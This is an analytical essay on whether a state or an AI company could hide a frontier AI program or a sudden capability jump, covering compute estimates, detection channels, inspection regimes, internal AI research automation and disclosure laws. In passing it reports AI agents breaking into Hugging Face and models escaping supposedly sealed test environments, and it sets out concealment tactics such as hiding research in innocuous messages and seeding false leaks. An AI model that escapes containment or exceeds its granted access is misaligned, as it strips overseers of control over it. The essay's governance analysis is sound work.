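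The industry figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect for 2026. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives $207 billion and calls all of it AI-related, which overstates the AI share. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and it serves many customers who don't use AI.

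In other ways the total is too low. It leaves out SpaceX, which expected to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. It may also miss most of the $41 billion cost of Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas, because Meta owns only 20% of them and will lease the buildings. Adding Anthropic's costs would count some spending twice, because much of what Anthropic pays is rent on machines that Amazon, Google and SpaceX have already counted.

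### Epoch's national project

In July 2025 Epoch AI calculated how much computing the United States could assemble if it spent the same share of its economy on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. It assumed that the government would start the project, take over private companies' AI chips, and have all the money and political support it needed, so that only the supply of chips and electricity would limit it.

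Epoch made the calculation in two ways. The first starts with the Apollo program's peak share, 0.8% of GDP or about $244 billion a year. If the project spent that for three years, put 80% of it into hardware, and got 30% more computing per dollar each year, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales. It starts with the $99 billion worth of AI hardware already in the country and adds about $230 billion a year, which gives 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. At 40% of peak speed for 100 days, that is:

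27 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations

Epoch's figure for the second method is somewhat higher, at about 3 × 10²⁹, and its headline result is 2 × 10²⁹. A training run of the headline size would use about 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch thinks the project would reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend.

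Epoch's estimate of the power needed, 7.4 GW, looks too low. At Abilene's efficiency, 27 million H100e would need about 22 GW of IT power, more than all 96 sites on Epoch's current list combined. Epoch's figure seems to be lower mainly because it scales power down in line with the 40% utilisation. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed can still draw most of its rated power, since it spends much of its time moving data. Newer chips would bring the 22 GW down, but probably not to 7.4 GW by 2027. It now seems doubtful that the 8.8 GW of gas-fired plants already planned for that year could supply the whole project, as Epoch argued.

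Epoch lists other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might persuade a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so many chips could push up their price. Engineers need time for trial runs before they can use a cluster hundreds of times larger than the last one.

Industry spending has since overtaken the budget in this exercise. The four companies in Fitzgerald's total now spend $244 billion in about three and a half months. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure investment into servers and networking. If the other three put in the same share, the four would spend about $475 billion on such equipment in 2026, twice the yearly hardware spending in Epoch's second calculation. This is a rough upper figure because it doesn't account for Amazon's spending on warehouses. However, Fitzgerald expects the four companies' total capital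 spending to reach about $1 trillion in 2027.

Anthropic alone has agreed to spend on roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. The half due through 2030 averages over $100 billion a year, close to the Manhattan Project's $122 billion. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* says the company's agreements cover more than 10 GW of new capacity, most of it not yet built.

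No organisation controls anything close to 27 million H100e in one place. Colossus 2, the largest known site by computing capacity, has 1.1 million, or 4% of that. A national project would therefore be noticed today mainly because it would take chips away from their owners. A smaller secret program, such as the one with 500,000 H100e, would not need to do this. It would cost about $16 billion, or roughly 2% of what the four companies will spend this year.

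### Where the analogy breaks down

Nobody enriched uranium for commercial reasons in 1944, so a visitor who recognised the process at Oak Ridge would have known what the place was for. A visitor to a hall full of Nvidia chips in 2026 would learn very little about its purpose, because companies use the same chips for chatbots and advertising. AI's huge civilian industry makes secrecy easier by giving a hidden program trained staff, suppliers and an innocent explanation for nearly everything it buys.

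Once nuclear power spread, nuclear weapons programs could also use civilian work as cover. Baker notes that the Iraqi bomb program inspectors missed was in buildings next to declared ones, and that it came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. A civilian AI industry also produces thousands of engineers who would recognise a frontier training run, but only if they could get inside the facility.

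AI programs are also easier to hide because they leave no physical residue. Airborne debris revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, and a network of 300 sensor stations now uses sound and air samples to detect others. Inspectors can also detect uranium enrichment from some distance, because centrifuges scatter distinctive particles. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A data center gives off heat, but the heat does not depend on whether the training works. A president relying on sensors would not learn of a rival's success the way Truman did in September 1949.

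Copying makes it easier to conceal how a program got its model. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors after stealing a bomb design, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary gigabit connection could transfer in about four and a half hours. The recipient can then skip the conspicuous training run, but still needs a lot of chips to run many copies.

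The owner of an AI model may not notice its theft, because copying the file leaves the original in place and no count would show a loss. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can treat missing uranium as a warning, and missing chips could be one too.

Satellites and sales records make secrecy harder today than in the 1940s. At that time, no camera could pass over Tennessee or the Urals every few days, and the War Department could commandeer supplies without a public company having to report the sale. Baker points out that AI's supply chain is also far more concentrated than uranium's.

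Financial disclosure reveals deal terms that the parties would rather keep private. When SpaceX filed to sell shares, its prospectus confirmed the previously undisclosed price of Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to PitchBook (2026). The filing also listed over 220,000 chips and over 300 MW of power, a useful check on Epoch's estimate of 340 MW.

Such documents have gaps. Anthropic blacked out a total for its computing commitments in its filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The address on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a San Francisco mail drop. More importantly, a state has no shareholders to inform.

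### Size, purpose and timing

The comparison suggests that a very large industrial effort is hard to hide. Both atomic programs needed workforces and supplies that outsiders noticed, and people watching AI today have better tools. The comparison is much weaker evidence that outsiders who see such an effort will understand it.

A foreign analyst who knew the cost of every secret American program could not have identified the atomic bomb project by cost alone. The B-29 bomber was the most expensive American project of the war, at about $3 billion, and the Manhattan Project took less than 1% of American war spending.

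The accounts would also have been misleading about timing. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944 and had fallen to $47 million by July 1945, when the first bomb exploded in New Mexico. An analyst tracking this spending might have concluded that the project was winding down or had failed, when in fact the expensive plants were finished and starting production. AI developers also pay for most of a cluster before they can train a model on it, so a fall in spending at a site could mean that the work there is about to produce a result.

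## Could a state hide a frontier program?

The atomic programs were too large to go unnoticed, but outsiders often misunderstood what they saw. People who think a state couldn't hide a frontier AI program expect today's observers to do better. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs vast amounts of compute.
2. Vast amounts of compute leave signatures.
3. Rival states are watching for those signatures.
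4. The rivals will interpret them correctly, and early enough to act.

All four are plausible, but the conclusion holds only if all of them are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true in a particular case, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Much of the recent debate concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal in July. A state that cheated could ruin the plan, so the project tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide.

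Whether a state could hide a frontier program depends partly on which state is cheating. The US government could use part of an American company's data center. China makes some of its own chips, and outsiders can only estimate how many. Most other countries would have to import nearly all their chips. A reader asked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team wrote the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, whether a drug cartel could hide such a program. The institute replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling as they do on other dangerous weapons technology, and that few people have the necessary skills.

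### How many chips would be enough?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. A machine that size would be extremely hard to hide. But a secret program might need far less, and some people think a few thousand chips would be enough.

Whether a state could hide a frontier program depends on whether it wants to match a model like Grok 4 or keep up with the frontier. In six months, 5,000 H100e could perform only about a tenth of Grok 4's training operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could match Grok 4 by about 2028, but the frontier would have moved by then. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a leading run in 2029 will use about 625 (5⁴) times as much compute as Grok 4's did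 in 2025.

A state with a few thousand chips could therefore train a model that matches an old frontier, but probably not the current one. This is reassuring if the danger comes only from the world's most capable model, but less so if companies' existing models are dangerous enough, because a small program could match them a few years later, or steal the weights and skip the training.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that researchers will probably discover and publish a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also suggest that progress depends on compute, but they tested existing methods, so they can't rule out a completely different one.

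AI research may need few chips. According to an early study cited by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, researchers used less computing capacity than 16 H100s to develop and test about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it covered. About two-thirds also took fewer than 10²² operations, which 16 H100s running at a third of peak speed could perform in 11 days. A state could easily hide that many chips in an ordinary office. A secret program is therefore much more certain to need vast compute for its final training run than for the research before it.

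### Where could a state put them?

A state that converted a factory would hide most of the construction, but not the cooling equipment. It would still need chips, and buying 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad would leave sales records.

China could avoid leaving a trail of foreign purchases by using its own chips, although Huawei's current ones would give off more heat. A converted factory full of domestic chips would still be large, but it is probably the hardest separate site to detect because it would leave less evidence of construction and chip purchases.

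Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. China might be able to use that many, but not secretly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks investigators would be very likely to notice even a less extreme version, in which a state buys large numbers of gaming chips and modifies them for AI.

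A state could run a secret frontier program inside a known data center, where its heat and chip deliveries would not look suspicious. This is the strongest objection to relying on physical signatures for detection. Vast compute does leave such signatures, but they help detect a secret program only if they differ from those of an open one.

### Would rivals be looking?

Governments certainly watch each other's AI programs, but they may not watch closely enough, just as the CIA paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb in the 1940s. AI gets far more attention now than atomic energy did then, partly because companies advertise what their models can do.

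Past monitoring of AI sites is a poor guide to how well analysts could find one that a state was trying to hide, because few builders of large sites have tried to conceal them. No treaty bans frontier training, so a state that wants a powerful model can usually build the data center openly and keep only the results secret. It would have much more reason to hide the site itself if an agreement limited AI, or if it expected rivals to sabotage the project. Satellite analysts would then be looking for a kind of site they had rarely, if ever, seen.

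A verification scheme has to allow for states that cheat, because countries only sometimes keep their promises. Iraq, for example, belonged to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty while it was working on a bomb. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan argues that governments frightened enough to sign a strict agreement would also be too frightened to break it. Another replied that a state always has some incentive to cheat, because an AI more powerful than the agreement allows could give it an advantage over its rivals. The first commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their promises anyway.

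### What China could divert before an agreement

Plan A would require the United States and China to tell each other where all their AI chips are and move almost all of them into data centers that the other could audit. Inspectors at chip factories would check that new chips also went to the audited sites. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the scheme in *Introducing Plan A*, which gives his own opinion and which the project has not endorsed. He expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to get ready.

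The AI Futures Project's main estimate covers the period before the audits begin. The project thinks that if China started diverting chips a year in advance, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the agreement without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project gives this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e.

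Several other figures from the debate sound similar but measure different things. The table converts them using the scenario's projection of 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029. The agreement would begin somewhat later, when the total could be higher.

| Figure | What it describes | Equivalent at 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1.4% | Compute China could divert without unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e |
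| 1.5 million H100e | Median estimate of that diversion | 0.75% of the total |
| 500,000 H100e | The covert project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% of the total |
| 98.5% | Existing chips the two governments could locate | 3 million H100e not located |
| About 99% | Compute in large data centers that states could declare | 2 million H100e elsewhere |

The 98.5% figure comes from Alexander's summary. It covers chips in both countries and depends on governments using the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The 99% figure comes from another summary of the plan, by Rodriguez and Cox, and describes where the chips are rather than how many investigators could find after someone tried to hide them. Neither figure measures past success. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for today's chips would leave about 5% unaccounted for.

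The estimate of what China could divert assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China's diversion effort is also competent. A less capable US government would miss more of what China diverted. China might also have more than a year to prepare, because governments could spend several years negotiating an agreement this ambitious, and anyone following the talks would know what was coming.

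Because detection must be "unambiguous," the United States might strongly suspect that 1.5 million H100e are missing and still count as having missed them. On the other hand, a member of the project pointed out that the median doesn't account for the chance of detection. It describes what China might start with, not what it could expect to keep hidden for ten years.

The diverted chips, 1.5 million H100e, would have about 1.4 times the capacity of Colossus 2. They would need about 1.2 GW at Abilene's efficiency, or about 440 MW if chips' energy efficiency improved by 40% a year for three more years. To hide them, China would have to divide them among several sites or disguise them as something ordinary. Running at a third of peak speed for six months, they could perform about 31 times as many operations as Grok 4's training took. If the current trend continues, that would be about a twentieth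 of the operations in a leading training run in 2029.

### Why the forecasters expect slow progress

The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project would fall far behind despite having so many chips. A reader calculated that, in the branch with 500,000 H100e, the covert project would reach the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. He asked why it would need more than ten years to do work that open developers were about to finish in one.

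The project answered that compute drives progress and the covert project would have very little of it. Of the 200 million H100e in the world, about half would be doing AI research and development:

100 million ÷ 500,000 = 200

If progress were proportional to compute, the covert project would need 200 years to do what everybody else could do in one. The forecast is much shorter, so it must assume that extra chips bring diminishing returns or that the covert project gets a lot of help from published research. The forecast also gives a less extreme comparison, in which a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement.

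Critics focus on the help a covert project would get from published research. Plan A would require developers to publish their algorithms, and it acknowledges that a major discovery would immediately reach any covert project. It argues that because algorithms spread and chips don't, most progress during the agreement should come from building more monitored data centers, while regulators slow the search for better methods. One critic doubts that regulators could tell a harmless technique from a dangerous one quickly enough. If he is right, a covert project could catch up much sooner than 2043.

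Chips also wear out. A commenter believes that most fail after about five years of use, which would ruin a ten-year project that couldn't replace them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it knows of no good estimate. At the 5% yearly failure rate CNAS guessed for heavily used A100s, about 60% of the chips would still be working after ten years, so breakdowns alone might not be much of an obstacle.

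The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They say they still have substantial uncertainty, and they think further work could improve the analysis considerably. They expect governments to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet. One forecaster gives such detectors only about a two-thirds chance of being possible in the scenario. Without them, the forecasters are less sure that a covert effort of that size would be detected, but they still think it very likely.

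How much a small covert project matters depends on what everyone else is doing. In Plan A, the open developers keep improving, so 100,000 hidden chips would give a secret project little advantage. Under a complete halt, a project with the same chips might slowly overtake the rest of the world. A critic replied that even a very clever AI would need factories and robots to take over, and that these would be conspicuous in a world without much AI. He thinks Plan A is more vulnerable because it would leave huge numbers of chips and robots for a secretly developed AI to use.

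### With and without inspections

The most reassuring estimates assume that states have agreed to let others check for hidden programs. Researchers are much more cautious about what a government could find without such an agreement.

| Researchers | Without the state's cooperation | With inspections or shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Plausible for large sites, weak against determined concealment | Inspectors check serial numbers, logs and code, and interview staff |
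| Scher and Thiergart | A state with the chips could probably hide 5,000 | Inspectors could check how a site had used its chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Sites of 10,000–100,000 H100e possible if somebody is hiding them | Tracking new chips is feasible |
| Baker and colleagues | National agencies often find violations before inspectors do | Power draw may distinguish development from deployment |
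| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No total given | 10,000–500,000 H100e might escape monitoring |
| AI Futures Project | No total given | Covert project very likely to be found |

The institute's range is one researcher's guess, which he introduces with "Nobody knows". He assumes supplier audits, inspections, whistleblower protection and checks on how owners use their chips. The range is 0.05% to 2.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025. It overlaps with the AI Futures Project's range for diverted chips, but both groups rely on similar assumptions about the chip supply chain, and both want an international agreement, which gives them a reason to hope that cheating would be manageable.

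Nobody in the table gives a comparable total for a world without an agreement, but the smuggling evidence gives a rough idea of how large it might be. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's AI compute, which is twice the highest share that the AI Futures Project thinks China could divert. Most of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary businesses, and an agreement might reveal them quickly, but foreign governments don't currently know where most of them are.

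Inspections could also cover people. The institute puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and its researcher guesses that losing the best 500 would slow progress in frontier algorithms to about a third of its current rate. An agreement could place auditors inside the organizations that employ such staff, much as the United States stations two resident government inspectors at every nuclear power plant. This would become less useful if AI systems took over the research, because interviews with staff would no longer cover most of the work.

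The institute's proposal would also require developers to report the code for any training run of more than 10²² operations. Inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved methods, so a covert team couldn't use a monitored cluster to test its ideas at scale, though it could still test them on hidden chips.

Inspections and intelligence work much better together than alone. Satellites or informants can give inspectors a reason to visit an undeclared site, and the inspectors can then look inside. If a state refuses all inspections, its rivals have only intelligence to rely on.

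### Combining the evidence

A government would not rely on a single kind of evidence. Suppose that it has four channels, namely satellites, chip records, intercepted communications and human informants, and that each has a 30% chance of detecting a particular program. If the channels are independent:

Chance that at least one detects it = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

If the channels all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%, the same as with one channel. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much depends on whether the channels share a weakness.

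A competent state would try to give them one. Putting the program in a known data center could defeat satellites and chip records with the same cover story, because both would show what observers expected to see. Intercepted messages might fit the story too, if the staff's daily business was mostly about ordinary AI work. An informant is different, since somebody who works on the program knows that the story is false. If the other three channels succeeded or failed together and the informant was independent, the chance of at least one detection would be:

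1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

States also differ in competence. Suppose half are careful, so that each channel has a 10% chance of detecting their programs, and half are careless, so that each channel has a 50% chance. The average is still 30%. With four channels, a government would detect a careless state's program 94% of the time and a careful state's only 34% of the time. The average across both is 64%, which would overstate the chance of detecting a program run by a rival with an excellent intelligence service.

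| How the channels behave | Chance that at least one detects the program |
|---|---|
| Independent, 30% each | 76% |
| Independent, average of careful and careless states | 64% |
| Three share a weakness, informant independent | 51% |
| Independent, careful state, 10% each | 34% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% |

The independent case looks too optimistic about detecting a competent state's program. The case where everything fails together is probably too pessimistic, because cover stories don't stop employees from talking to their friends, and investigators get several chances over the years to find a large program. The figures for a shared weakness seem more accurate for a program inside a known data center. A separate hidden site would be riskier for the state, since it would need different deceptions for the cooling equipment, the chip purchases and the staff, and any of them could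 fail.

A discovery through one channel also makes discovery through the others much more likely. A satellite analyst could learn where to look from a suspicious chip order, much as the Bitterfeld shipping papers led American intelligence to Elektrostal.

A careful government usually wants confirmation. If four independent channels each had a 30% chance of detecting a program, there would be a 76% chance that at least one detected it. If the government waited for at least two to do so, the probability would fall to 35%. Follow-up work could raise that figure, but it would take time.

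### When would suspicion be enough?

A government can have good evidence and still fail to understand it or act firmly on it in time. The calcium from Bitterfeld pointed to large Soviet reactors in 1947, but analysts trusted their uranium estimates instead. US officials were suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, but its Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips long afterwards.

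Modern analysts know about these failures and have better data, but they also risk accusing the wrong site. A search that wrongly flags a few data centers in every hundred would mostly produce false alarms. Even with better data, more caution would reduce false alarms but delay a correct warning.

A commenter on Plan A thinks its designers worry too much about a state that openly leaves the agreement or builds a secret data center. He expects steady, deniable cheating that never quite justifies retaliation. He notes that the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute, but sets no similar targets for violations such as hiding research in messages that look harmless. Even if inspectors met the compute target, 0.1% of 200 million H100 equivalents could go unverified. Those 200,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in about six weeks.

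The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would deal with ambiguity by putting the burden of proof on the suspected state. One of its researchers expects that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everybody would demand proof of compliance and threaten to destroy the infrastructure of any state that couldn't provide it. Leaders could then act on suspicion alone. But a state may refuse an inspection to protect ordinary military secrets, and bombing its data center could start a war over a program that didn't exist.

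How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do with it. A 20% chance that a site is hiding something may justify a request to visit, but not an airstrike. An agreement with challenge inspections makes weak evidence more useful because it gives governments a fairly easy way to check. Without such an agreement, a suspicious government can spy more or tighten export controls. It may also speed up its own AI program, which is dangerous if the suspicion is wrong.

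A government would also have to judge how advanced the program was. The institute's researcher discusses running a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as a suspected covert program might have, to see what a team could achieve with them. He has mixed feelings about the idea because it would mean deliberately doing research that the agreement was supposed to stop. The results would also be misleading if the covert team had a better method.

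The time available may matter more than any of this. The commenter who expected states to keep their promises also put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70%. He was imagining a world where governments had already dismantled the chip industry, and he gave no time limit. If that 70% applied to a ten-year project with the same risk of discovery every year, the yearly chance would be about 11%. Over two years it would be only 21%:

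1 − 0.3^(2/10) ≈ 21%

If the AI Futures Project is right that a covert project would need more than a decade, even slow investigators would probably find it in time, but they would probably miss it if a better method or a stolen model cut the work to two years.

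## Could a company hide a decisive advance?

Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could hide a sudden gain in what its models can do, though it couldn't hide that it runs a frontier program. Outsiders know many of the three companies' sites and roughly what they spend. A few months of secrecy, rather than two years, might be enough for one of them to get out of reach of its rivals, or of a government that wanted to intervene.

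Most of the debate is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research, build better AI researchers and soon surpass people at almost everything. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". In the AI Futures Project's essay on training AGI in secret, Kokotajlo expects the first AGI to be a closely guarded secret for some months by default.

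A delay of a few months hides more when progress is faster:

Unseen progress = length of delay × speed-up

If AI improved at twice its old rate, Kokotajlo's delay of three to nine months would hide six to eighteen months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it would hide two and a half to seven and a half years. Progress that felt smooth to the company's staff could then look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

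### Reasons to keep quiet

AI companies like publicity, so anyone who argues that they would hide a decisive advance has to explain why they would change. Kokotajlo thinks their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and being shut down or slowed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds the fear of nationalisation and of theft by a foreign state. It also predicts that companies will care less about customers, because a model that can do AI research may be more valuable to a company when used for research than when sold.

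Few people would have to know about the advance. Kokotajlo imagines it being known to a few teams in a sealed-off part of the company, plus the company's leaders and security staff. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the newest systems are safe. In the simple leak model, with the illustrative 1 in 1,000 chance that each person who knows will leak in a given year, the chance of a leak within six months is about 93% if all 5,300 of Anthropic's employees know the secret, but about 2.5% if only 50 do.

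Those 50 people would need a lot of help, which AI could provide. Companies can record everything an AI worker reads and writes, erase its memory, and give it no contact with the outside world. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a small group of scientists could direct thousands of these workers, while the company moved junior staff to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave of departures.

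Later events contradict the post's claim that AI systems cannot leave their workplace. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's models have also escaped test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Replacing people with AI reduces the number of possible whistleblowers, but the AI systems may expose the project by accident.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

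Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee. No part of the work had reached AL5, the level at which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI could find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution alone.

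These figures support the claim that AI can do much of the labour. They are weaker evidence that a company could hide an advance from most of its staff, because a person still supervises the work that Claude leads. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which show how people work but not how many of them could be left out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and proposes also tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time.

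Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that, according to the company, human code review has already become the bottleneck. A company in a hurry could skip some of that review, but it would then know less about what its own systems were doing.

### Has the pace doubled?

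Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In a private version of the report, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

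The public knows about the private version because Anthropic showed it to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Between August and October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. This differs from Anthropic's measure, which compares research with AI to research without it, but METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

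METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined scale of test scores. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

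METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A government that tracked Anthropic's chips perfectly would therefore have had no reason to expect it. Test scores for public models gave some indication, but they could also be read as one big jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, as thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successor). Adding the internal models made that reading much harder to defend.

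In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

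This was a small discrepancy, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic invited METR in, which a company set on secrecy would not have done. But it shows how a company can give the public the wrong impression without hiding chips or lying outright, by publishing a cautious figure and keeping its doubts about that figure private.

### Investors and customers

Investors reward visible progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was writing its report, so Anthropic had a strong reason to advertise a lead. Customers also provide feedback that may help with training. Kokotajlo accepts that if the best route to AGI turned out to be learning from millions of conversations with users, a company would find that hard to conceal.

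Besides selling weaker models, a company could use its best one to make money quietly. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests finance, where a few very good ideas can be worth a great deal. The company could still do this after going public. US law forbids listed companies to mislead investors but does not generally require them to announce every important development as soon as it happens.

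A company can apparently keep training new models without releasing each one. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and they contributed to the acceleration that METR measured. Earlier customers may still have supplied useful data, which a company would lose if it stopped selling altogether, but it would have little reason to do that.

An outsider might notice that a company had far more chips than it needed to serve its customers. Working this out would require knowing how many customers it had, how much they used the models and how much compute each answer took, and companies keep much of that private. The company could also say that the remaining chips were being used for ordinary research, which would be true in a sense.

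### Staff who talk

Employees carry methods to rival firms, and some speak publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A secret that thousands of staff knew would probably reach other companies within months.

Outsiders might not believe a leak about an advance. thezvi notes that people with inside information had been warning loudly for some time, yet METR's findings still surprised many readers, and even METR's own team had not expected so much acceleration. A commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a company could make this worse by encouraging false leaks, so that nobody would believe a real one. The commenter wonders whether OpenAI has done this, but offers no good evidence.

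Companies can also discourage people from talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but fear of speaking could delay a warning even if OpenAI is right.

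Keeping an advance to a small team limits how much the company gains from it. METR reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That is only their impression, and the company as a whole sped up far less. Still, a company that limited such a model to 50 people would give up whatever it could have added to everyone else's work. Secrecy therefore conflicts with using the model widely until AI can do nearly all the research itself.

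### Governments and spies

A company's own government can demand documents, sometimes tests models before release, and has only a few frontier companies to watch. One commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* thinks governments would know which firms to police if only one or two could start an intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo expects companies to tell the White House about their projects. A president who first heard about a dangerous project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it might treat the whistleblower as a traitor. If Kokotajlo is right, letting the government in would protect the secret from everyone else. But this is a prediction about how politicians would behave, and a president might instead want to take over the project or boast about it.

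Foreign spies would probably learn something too. Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese government would find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public did, just as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. One historical case is weak evidence about modern companies, which may have better or worse security than Los Alamos. Spying is also a poor substitute for disclosure, because a foreign service that discovers an advance has no reason to tell the public.

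### What disclosure laws require

California has the most direct rule on models that a company uses only internally. The table compares its law, as enacted, with those of New York and the European Union.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
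| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident, within 15 days; for the larger companies, also any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | A safety incident, within 72 hours | A model passing 10²⁵ operations, within two weeks; a serious incident |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
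| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

Training Grok 4 took about five times as many operations as California's threshold and about 50 times as many as the EU's, so today's leading models exceed both.

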